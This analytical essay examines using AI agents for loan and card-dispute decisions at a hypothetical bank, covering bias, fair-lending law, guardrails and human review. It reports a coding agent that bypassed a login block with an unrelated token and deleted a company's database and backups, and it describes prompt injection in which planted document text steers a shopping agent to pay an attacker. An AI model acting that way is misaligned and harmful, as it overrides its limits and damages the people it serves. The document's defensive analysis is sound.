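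Real agents seem to fail in both ways, repeatedly on some cases and unpredictably on others. In *E-Bench*, the best model, Kimi-K3, completed 73.8% of tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 40% of them all three times it tried and failed about 2% all three times. It actually completed 59% every time and failed 12% every time, and its results on the remaining 29% varied between attempts. Three attempts are too few to classify any single task with confidence, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

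The first kind is the greater danger for fairness, because the cases that always fail may belong to the same sort of person, such as someone with two employers. The second kind favours persistent customers. If the nurse applied again next week, the agent might read her payslips correctly, but most people who are refused have no reason to expect a different result from a second try.

### Identical borrowers of different races

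Benchmarks such as τ-Banking test whether an agent follows a policy, but not whether it follows the policy equally well for everyone. Researchers test this with matched applications, which are copies of the same file that differ only in a personal characteristic.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. The gap was largest for people with low scores and for riskier loans. This is a concern because borderline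 files, such as the nurse's at Larch, leave a model the most room for judgement.

When the researchers instructed the model to use no bias in its decisions, the racial gap in approvals almost disappeared. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), found similar gaps across several generations of models, including when only a name or location hinted at the applicant's race. Simple changes to the instructions again reduced the gaps.

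This is encouraging, but the instruction may not work for the next model, or when the clues to a person's race are subtle, so Larch would have to repeat the experiment after each update. The instruction also works only against bias that comes from race itself. If Black applicants at Larch more often had two employers, an agent that overlooked second payslips would hurt them more than other applicants, and telling it to ignore race would not fix that.

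The experiments also leave out much of what an agent does. The models advised on finished applications, whereas Larch's agent also assembles the file. Testing only the final recommendation would miss any bias in how the file was assembled. A fuller test would send matched customers through the whole process and count how many of their applications lapse.

There is less comparable evidence on insurance. In a lawsuit that began in 2022, Black homeowners accused the insurer State Farm of using automated screening that caused them more delays and paperwork when they filed claims. They relied partly on a survey of about 800 policyholders, and in 2023 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. A survey can show that Black customers waited longer, but it can't isolate how much of the delay the software caused, as a matched experiment could. Matched experiments would work well for roof claims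 and refunds, since an insurer or a shop could send its own agent identical photographs under different names.

### What an approval ratio can show

Larch can also compare outcomes without altering any files. Suppose it runs the loan agent on old applications, 1,000 from white applicants and 400 from Black applicants. The agent approves 600 of the white applicants (60%) and 180 of the Black applicants (45%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives 0.75.

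A common benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.8. US agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring, and analysts have borrowed it for lending. Larch's agent falls below it. With this many files, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. With only 20 Black applicants, nine approvals would also be a 45% rate, but an agent that gave every applicant a 60% chance of approval would approve nine or fewer of the 20 about one time in eight.

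The ratio does not show that the agent treated anyone differently because of race. Suppose the agent approves 90% of applicants with low debts and 15% of those with high debts, whatever their race. If 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have low debts, the approval rates are 60% and 45%. Larch would then have to ask whether its debt rule is a good one. If people with high debts usually fail to repay, the rule has a purpose. If they repay about as often as others do, the rule excludes a larger share of Black applicants without good reason.

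A good approval ratio can also be misleading. If 500 white and 500 Black applicants all meet Larch's policy, and the agent wrongly refuses five of the white applicants and 25 of the Black applicants, it approves 99% and 95%, a ratio of 0.96. But it wrongly refuses Black applicants five times as often. The rate of wrongful refusals in each group is therefore a better measure for an agent that is supposed to apply a written policy, although it takes more work because someone has to establish the right answer in every file.

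A more basic problem is that Larch generally does not know its applicants' race. Mortgage lenders have to collect this information, but Regulation B mostly forbids asking for it on personal loans. Analysts usually estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, and the estimates are often wrong for individuals. The bank could use its files to measure directly the gap for people with two employers.

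### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

If the ratio is low, the next step is to ask whether Larch could meet its needs in another way. Suppose it tests three versions of the agent's instructions on old files where it knows who repaid:

| Version | Approval ratio | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the latest month's payslips | 0.75 | 4.0% |
| Averages six months of income from every employer | 0.84 | 4.0% |
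| Ignores existing debts | 0.93 | 7.0% |

The second version is a less discriminatory alternative because it narrows the gap without increasing defaults. The third narrows it further, but Larch would lose money and lend to more people who can't repay. Real choices are seldom this clear. If the second version had a default rate of 4.2%, the bank and its critics might well disagree about whether it served the bank equally well.

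Such alternatives are often available because many different models predict repayment about equally well while refusing different people. Agents make the search faster, since a bank can rewrite an instruction in minutes instead of rebuilding a scorecard. But an agent's answers vary from run to run, so if Larch tries 200 versions of an instruction, the best one will look good partly by luck. Larch should therefore run each version several times and confirm the best one on files that it did not use in the search.

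### The end of the federal effects test

For about fifty years, US lenders had a legal reason to do this work. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral policy could be unlawful without proof that the lender meant to discriminate. It was enough that the policy hurt a protected group disproportionately and had no legitimate business justification. Even a justified policy could be unlawful if an alternative would serve the lender as well with less harm.

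In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing this doctrine from it. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed the change. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), it adopted the rule as proposed. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

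The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action, and the bureau finds no such language in this Act. The original rule relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau acknowledges these reports but gives the text more weight. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account when they design their policies, or avoid new methods because they cannot predict the effect on each group.

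Opponents replied that the statute's text does support these claims, and that the doctrine matters more as AI makes lending decisions harder to inspect. They have the better argument on the last point. After the change, a lender still may not treat people differently because of race, or deliberately use something else as a substitute for it. But when an agent overlooks second payslips, neither the agent nor the employee who installed it has a discriminatory motive to uncover. Venable adds that the bureau had already shifted its supervision toward direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A matched experiment might still help a customer under this narrower law because it can show that race changed the result, but an approval ratio alone is now much weaker evidence.

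Other federal agencies have done the same. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But on 29 October the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community lenders and developers sued to restore the old protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the CFPB's rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

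A legal commentary on Mondaq warns lenders not to abandon their disparate-impact analyses, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still provide for disparate-impact liability. The Fair Housing Act would cover a mortgage but not the nurse's loan to pay off her credit cards, so her protection now depends largely on which state she lives in. State rules also face challenges. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

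This episode complicates the argument that existing duties are enough. In American lending, that argument relied on a broad ban on discrimination, which a federal agency has narrowed just as banks are starting to use agents. British lenders still face a comparable test, because the Equality Act 2010 forbids neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason.

### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

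In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle Massachusetts's allegations about its lending models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The company used algorithmic underwriting models, not agents, and no court ruled on the allegations.

Earnest assessed loan applicants partly by the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different results because one had attended a college whose borrowers defaulted more often. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some people because of their immigration status.

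The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its staff. A model trained on such decisions can reproduce the prejudices behind them for every later applicant. The state said that some of the company's adverse action notices were inaccurate as well. Earnest agreed to drop the variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the attorney general.

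Paul Hastings, a law firm, points out that the state relied on the federal credit statute as well as its own law. A similar case today would have to rely more on state law. It might also be harder to investigate if the lender used an agent. Earnest's staff put the default rate into the model, where an examiner could find it. An agent that can search the web might look up the nurse's college on its own, decide that its default rate is relevant, and do this for only some applicants. A list of approved inputs would not reveal that, so examiners would need to see what the agent looked up and test how its decisions affect different groups.

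### How people compare

People are inconsistent too, so inconsistency in agents doesn't show that customers would be better off with people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues studied underwriters and claims adjusters who worked for the same insurer under the same policies. When underwriters priced the same cases independently, two underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55%. Executives had expected about 10%. When claims adjusters valued the same claims, the typical difference was 43%.

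The evidence on race is more mixed. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential data on mortgage applications and found that differences in credit risk explain most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it. But *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had worse access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller and the gaps in cost slightly larger.

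That last result favours automation, but the software applies fixed criteria and is not given the applicant's race. The result is therefore stronger support for letting a scorecard decide than for letting a language model read the file and form an opinion. Readers also cannot directly compare these figures with Bowen and colleagues' results, because the human studies measure gaps among real borrowers, whose files differ in ways that researchers cannot fully see, while the experiments measure how a model responds to artificial copies.

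The benchmarks similarly lack a baseline for ordinary staff. Reviewers confirmed that a person can solve every τ-Banking task, but we can't tell from this how often a tired employee with forty cases to finish would do so. A model that completed 51% of the tasks would be an improvement if ordinary staff completed 45%, but far worse than the staff if they completed 90%.

### Evidence that would settle the question

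The most useful study would give the same cases to agents and to ordinary staff. Researchers could take several thousand old loan files and disputes, have a panel of experts decide the right answer to each, and add matched copies that change the applicant's name, address or number of employers. The agents would use the tools and instructions they would have in practice, and decide each case at least eight times. Employees would work under their normal time pressure, without knowing which files belonged to the study. Researchers would publish the rates of wrongful refusals for each group, not just the averages. The files would need to include enough people like the nurse, because a clean trial would be weak evidence about groups that barely appear in it.

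If agents made fewer wrongful refusals than staff for every group of customers, accuracy would be a much weaker reason to require human decisions, though respect for customers would still be a reason. If agents did better on average but worse for some groups, that would support giving them autonomy in steps, with human review for the groups at risk. If they did worse for groups that nobody had thought to check before the study, it would be hard to trust any company to decide those steps for itself.

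Larch cannot tell from old files whether the policy itself is fair, because it does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, lenders could approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally turn down. One percent of Larch's refusals would be only eight loans a month, so several banks would have to pool their results. The banks would lose some money on these loans, and some borrowers would end up with debts they could not repay, so the loans would need to be small.

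A bank has little reason to publish a study of whether its agent applies policy consistently and fairly if the agent does badly. Banking supervisors are better placed to run such a study, since they can require the same test at many banks and publish the results without naming the banks.

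## Whether limits outside the model can contain its mistakes

Without such a study, Larch Bank has to assume that its agents will sometimes be badly wrong. That matters less if guardrails can keep a wrong decision from doing much damage.

### Instructions and limits

Suppose Larch writes in the dispute agent's prompt, "Never credit more than $300 without approval." The model reads this instruction along with the policy manual, the cardholder's messages and the merchant's documents. It will usually comply, but it can still request a $900 credit, and if the payment system accepts any well-formed request, the credit goes through. If ordinary software instead compares each amount with $300 before running the tool, the request fails regardless of why the model made it.

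*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such limits on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks will cancel a ticket even when the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of its failures, an agent built on GPT-4o mini left the database wrong without producing any error message. Adding four software checks that could reject a change before it happened raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat of the experiment found almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was not repeated. The checks added little in retail tasks, where the tools already rejected forbidden changes. Larch should therefore find out which of its own systems reject improper requests and which rely on trained employees not to make them.

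### The agent's identity and permissions

If the dispute agent uses an employee's login, Larch's records will show that the employee rejected the claim, and the agent can do everything the employee can. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns against sharing logins this way and against long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them. It recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, with narrow permissions. For the dispute over the missing chair, Larch could issue the agent a credential that opens only that cardholder's file and expires when the case closes.

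A system that receives the agent's request also needs to check who authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that link each instance of an AI system to an accountable party. *Provable Authority* (2026) applies the idea inside organisations by checking an agent against the same record of authority that governs employees. If a junior clerk at Larch may credit $300 per case and $5,000 a day, the agent could have the same limits. The protocol reserves each amount against the daily limit before payment, so two copies of the agent cannot both spend the last $300.

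US standards for agents are unfinished. NIST launched an initiative on them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked, among other things, how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Larch can already use the guidelines NIST (2026) finalised in September on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software into a system. NIST's (2026) report on attacks against agents, released on 9 November, is still a draft.

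In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), says the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem and looked for a way around it. It found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

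A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion. A stop switch would not have helped, because nobody could have reached it in nine seconds. The agent was not deciding any customer's case, but the same mistake is possible at Larch if a credential for reading disputes can also close accounts.

### Checking the facts and the rules

When the dispute agent requests an action, software should check the facts behind it without relying on the agent's account. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up the facts in the company's records. In the chair case, such a system could confirm that the payment was $240 and check with the carrier whether the tracking number matches the cardholder's address, but it could not determine whether a blurry photo shows the right chair.

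A rules engine can then block the request. Larch might forbid a second credit for the same dispute, or a rejection before the agent has opened the merchant's evidence. The second rule would stop an agent from denying unread claims to save time. But software can only confirm that the agent opened the file, not that it understood the contents.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules that ordinary software enforced. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. A second language model can also check compliance, including with requirements that are hard to write as rules. *PolicyGuide* (2026) takes this approach but describes it as a probabilistic aid and advises against using it as the only control for high-stakes actions.

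Rules can be wrong too. In one early version of *NOMOS*, the instruction to authenticate customers before any action became a rule that also blocked the lookups needed to authenticate them, so no conversation could start. Another rule blocked 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that had succeeded without it. Of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues tested, one was right all 161 times it blocked something, while another was right only 5% of the time. Larch should therefore replay each new rule on old disputes to see which proper decisions it would have blocked.

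A limit outside the model also needs a rule for what happens when a check breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed in that case, while *LEANGUARD* blocks it. Blocking is safer for a payment, but letting the action proceed is safer when the agent is trying to freeze a stolen card.

### Caps, approvals and delays

A limit on each payment is not enough. An agent that malfunctions and posts one $300 credit every second would pay out $1.08 million in an hour without exceeding the per-payment limit. If Larch also caps total credits at $40,000 a day, the software stops the agent after 133 credits, or a little over two minutes.

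Companies have a reason to cap payouts, but customers also need a cap on rejections. If Larch normally rejects about 100 disputes a day, it could send every rejection after the 150th to its staff. This would catch a fault that caused a sudden jump in rejections, but it would miss an agent that wrongly rejected 20 people a day while the total stayed near 100.

Some actions need a second approval because Larch cannot easily undo them. Software can make sure that the approval applies to the right action, even if the person giving it hasn't read the file carefully. If an employee agrees on Monday to take back the cardholder's temporary $240, and the merchant admits on Tuesday that the chair never shipped, the approval should no longer be valid. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that a delayed action can run after the conditions under which somebody approved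 it have changed. In *LEANGUARD*, a confirmation covers one exact action, works once and applies only to the state of the records when it was given. The system also logs each action before running it, so an agent that gets no reply cannot try again and take back the same $240 twice.

A delay helps when nobody has noticed the mistake yet. Larch could tell the cardholder that it will reverse his credit in five business days unless he sends new evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that after the PocketOS incident, the cloud provider restored the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions. But a delay is useful only if the person harmed hears about it in time and knows whom to contact. It also doesn't help with a loan refusal, because the nurse would just wait longer for the same wrong answer.

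The last limit is a stop switch. Larch should name an employee who can use it without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and weekends. That employee's bonus should not depend on how many disputes the agent closes. The switch has to cancel the agent's credentials and queued actions as well as end the conversation, because other agents may still be working on tasks it gave them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends checking and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but this advice also suits a bank.

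### What the dispute agent may do

With these limits, Larch could give its dispute agent the following permissions:

| May do alone | Needs a person's approval | May never do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the disputed payment and the cardholder's past disputes | Reject a claim | Open the files of unrelated customers |
| Ask the cardholder or merchant for evidence | Take back a temporary credit | Send money to an account that the merchant or a document names |
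| Post one temporary credit of up to $300 per dispute | Post a larger credit | Close an account |
| Block a card at once | Keep the card blocked for more than an hour | Change a customer's address or phone number |
| Draft a letter | Send a letter that denies a claim | Change its own limits or approve its own requests |

For the actions in the right-hand column, it is safest to give the agent no tool. The credit tool, for example, could accept only a dispute number and an amount, and always pay the account that the disputed payment came from. The agent then could not send the money elsewhere, even if a document contained instructions to do so.

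Larch should revisit the table after any change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or mandate, as Dimitriadis told Daly.

### When a document contains instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A merchant's delivery record might contain an instruction to the agent, perhaps invisible to a human reader, to close the case in the merchant's favour. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a planted note leads a shop's agent to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. *LEANGUARD* blocks the charge because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed it.

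The stronger defence keeps untrusted text away from the agent that chooses actions. Larch could have one model, with no other tools, read the merchant's document and fill in a short form with the carrier, the tracking number and the delivery date. Software would check that the date field contains a date, and a separate agent would decide what to do after seeing only the form. Hidden text could still make the reading model enter a false delivery date, but an instruction to issue a payment could not reach the second agent. Larch can check the delivery date with the carrier, as it would any other claim.

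*Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly records where each value in a proposed action came from. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies a simpler principle, the Agents Rule of Two, under which no agent should combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to change things in a single session. A dispute agent that reads merchants' files, sees account records and posts credits combines all three, so Larch would have to split its work to follow this rule.

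However, the form loses information. It may have no field for the nurse's explanation that she has worked at both hospitals for six years, and supporters of a human decision want someone to hear reasons like this.

### What guardrails cost

Several of these experiments measured how often attacks succeeded and how many of the user's own tasks the agent still completed. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another guardrail, for comparison. The table also includes *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), which tested limits on what an agent may do over a whole session.

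| Guardrail and test | Successful attacks, without and with | Users' tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS*, banking (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, banking (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| Session limits, banking (Muruaga) | 75% → 0% for stolen money | 68.8% → 50.0%, or 58.8% with human approvals |
| Read-only access, seven fields (Sankar and colleagues) | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

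Muruaga measured completed tasks while attacks were under way, so the last column is not fully comparable. The read-only result is the most extreme because many tasks required changes the agent was not permitted to make. Guardrails that only enforce company policy can reduce task completion much less. On τ²-bench, agents took at least 33 actions that *LEANGUARD*'s rules forbade when running without it, and none when running with it. Adding it lowered task completion from 72.7% to 70.9% when agents were told which rule they had broken, and to 68.9% when they were not.

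Separating untrusted text also reduces how many tasks an agent completes. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL, a system that restricts what untrusted data can influence, lowered the task completion rate by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

At Larch, a guardrail that lowered the agent's completion rate by eight percentage points would send about 800 more disputes a month to employees, which would cost $3,200 at $4 each. If ten disputes a month contained planted instructions and 46.5% of them worked, a $300 cap would limit the loss to about $1,400 without the guardrail. On these figures, the guardrail would save as much as it costs at about 23 attempts a month. Fraudsters repeat tricks that work, so Larch should not assume that the number will stay at ten. The cap also does not protect customers' data.

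### When every action is allowed but the sequence is not

Critics object that nobody can write a rule against every harmful action in advance. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent can cause trouble by taking an unexpected action toward its assigned goal. The usual answer is to list what the agent may do and deny everything else. Larch does not have to foresee that an agent might close an account to end a dispute, because closing accounts is not on the list. This works well for actions that a dispute never requires, but it stops some helpful actions that nobody thought to allow.

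Allowed actions can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose Larch has a general service agent that is allowed to update a customer's address and mail a replacement card. Each action is routine, but a thief who gets the agent to do both receives a working card. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes this kind of risk, in which an action looks reasonable alone but should not go ahead given what came before it.

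Muruaga's system keeps a history of each session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. It also sets budgets that an agent cannot raise, including one for irreversible actions. The list of forbidden combinations grows with the outcomes a company wants to prevent, not the number of tools, so the banking test needed only five pairs and three longer sequences. But the list has to be complete. In another test, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

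The history also resets with each session. A thief could change the address on Monday and order the card on Tuesday, and the system would allow both. Larch could prevent this by keeping the history with the customer's account and, for instance, requiring a person to approve any card mailed within 30 days of an address change. Honest customers who have just moved would wait longer for their cards.

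A list of this kind doesn't help a cardholder whose honest claim the agent rejects for a bad reason. Muruaga acknowledges this limit, writing that the system controls what authority an agent can exercise and not "whether a single authorized action is the right one". Guardrails are good at preventing an agent from exceeding its job, but their main weakness for consequential decisions is that an agent can wrongly refuse a loan or reject a claim without exceeding its job.

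### Two designs for the loan decision

Larch can respond by giving the loan agent a smaller job. The agent could gather and check the evidence and leave the decision to a validated scorecard and the 40% rule, rather than read the file and decide the case itself.

| | Scorecard and rules decide | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Same application twice | Same result, if the agent finds the same figures | Result may differ |
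| Testing | Larch validates the formula and checks each figure | Larch has to test decisions on whole files after every model update |
| Hidden text in a document | May change a figure | May change a figure or sway the decision directly |
| Unusual circumstances | Count only if the formula includes them | Agent can take them into account |

Letting the scorecard decide would not have helped the nurse, because Larch would still have relied on the agent's wrong income figure. But it limits which applicants such a mistake can affect. An agent that decides freely could refuse anyone because of a misread payslip, whereas under the 40% rule, an income figure that is 10% too low changes the outcome only for people whose true ratio is between 36% and 40%. If the agent makes this mistake in 40 files a month and one applicant in ten falls in that range, about four people a month are wrongly refused.

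The scorecard also uses a known set of figures, so Larch can check each one. It could compare the agent's income figure with the applicant's bank deposits, or show the figure to the applicant before deciding. The nurse would have spotted the missing $400. Some applicants would claim more than they earn, but Larch could ask them for proof.

The case for letting the agent decide is strongest for people whom formulas serve badly. A recent immigrant may have no US credit history but ten years of rent receipts, and the nurse's second job may be more secure than many full-time ones. An agent can consider such evidence, but the experiments on race and mortgages give reason to worry that it would do so unevenly.

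A third arrangement keeps much of this advantage. Suppose the scorecard clearly approves 1,150 of Larch's 2,000 applicants and clearly refuses 600, leaving 250 near the line. The agent could review those 250 files and approve applicants or refer them to a loan officer, but not refuse them. Most of its mistakes would then be bad loans, which are easier to detect than wrongful refusals. Larch would still have to check that the agent does not favour one group of applicants over another. For now this seems the better choice for most lenders, because agents, unlike scorecards, still give inconsistent answers when they repeat a task.

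### Testing for the worst case

Tests of guardrails usually count what an agent did wrong. Zhou and Zhang argue that these tests should also examine what unauthorised effects the agent could still have caused. An agent might behave well for 3,000 disputes while holding a credential that would let it close every account at the bank.

Muruaga's attack test is useful to copy because it inserts the harmful action directly, whether or not the language model would have fallen for a trick. Larch could do the same by giving its security staff the dispute agent's credentials on a copy of its systems and asking them to do as much damage as possible in a day. If the limits work, the staff should manage no more than $40,000 in improper credits and no wrongful rejections without an employee's approval. They might also block every card they can reach, which would show that Larch needs a cap on blocked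 cards too.

A second test would measure how much the guardrails harm honest customers. Larch could run several thousand old disputes with and without the guardrails, and count how many proper decisions they blocked or delayed, and for which customers. These numbers cannot be taken from the published experiments, which mostly use invented companies and simulated customers rather than a real bank.

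There is a strong case for letting agents settle small disputes alone if the worst day is tolerable and few honest customers have to wait. If Larch can make the worst day tolerable only by sending most disputes to its employees, it has little reason to use an agent that acts alone. Neither test would show how many of the loan agent's refusals are wrong, because a wrongful refusal can stay within every limit.

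## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

Guardrails can miss a wrongful refusal, so the last check on the nurse's case may be the loan officer who reads her file. Laws and company policies rely on human review more than on any other safeguard, but it protects her only if the officer notices that $400 a month is missing from an otherwise tidy file.

### Trusting the agent too much or too little

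*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, causes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A loan officer makes an error of commission if he signs the nurse's refusal because the agent put her income at $3,600. He makes an error of omission if he misses a problem in a file he never opened because the agent had marked it as complete.

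*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research showing that people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot on their minds. An officer with forty files to clear has good reason to spend less time on advice that is nearly always right, so skipping checks isn't necessarily laziness.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means overriding sound advice. A company that urges reviewers to be more sceptical may just replace one error with the other.

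### What happens when the advice is wrong

Some of the most alarming figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, few hospitals or banks would keep a system that was wrong that often.

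*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing the AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the test that most closely resembles supervising an agent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked them to approve its actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more requests.

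Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most such approvals with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by missing a mistake. A loan officer who signs a refusal has more reason to check carefully, but a missing payslip is much harder to spot than a dangerous command.

Reviewers may also do better in their own jobs than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real work.

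### What loan officers do

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments with professionals. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose one applicant from each pair to receive a small loan, and earned more if the borrower repaid. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations either from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

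The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate. Those participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. Neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Reviewers can therefore ignore much of an AI's useful advice and still be influenced by its bias.

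A field experiment with loan officers gives more reason for optimism. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied officers who worked with an accurate lending algorithm. Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the officers and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. The gain came from a few cases in which officers corrected the algorithm, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Officers who could see the main factors behind a recommendation did not disagree much more often, but they chose those cases better, typically disagreeing when the factors seemed to contradict each other. They rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more bad loans.

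This is the best evidence that review could work at Larch, but the nurse's case differs because Larch's agent also assembles the file. If the agent overlooks the second hospital's payslips, every factor it shows the officer will fit the lower income, so the officer will see no contradiction.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that risk recommendations did not significantly improve judges' bail decisions, and that judges who overrode them were not reliably right. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice at a large European savings bank did not make the advice worse. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

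Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. This suggests that a loan officer who phones the nurse is more likely to help than one who rereads the agent's summary.

### Ten thousand disputes at three minutes each

If Larch's employees spend three minutes reviewing each of its 10,000 monthly disputes, the work takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewers catch half of its errors, they correct 100 errors a month and miss another 100.

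A reviewer at this pace sees 20 disputes an hour and, on average, one wrong decision every two and a half hours. The other 9,800 decisions are correct, and the reviewer could wrongly overturn any of them. The table shows how much this matters. Its last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Reviewers' performance | Agent's errors that remain | New errors by reviewers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
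| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Catch half, overturn no sound decisions | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catch half, overturn 1% of sound decisions | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| Catch half, overturn 2% of sound decisions | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| Catch 13.6%, overturn no sound decisions | 173 | 0 | 173 |

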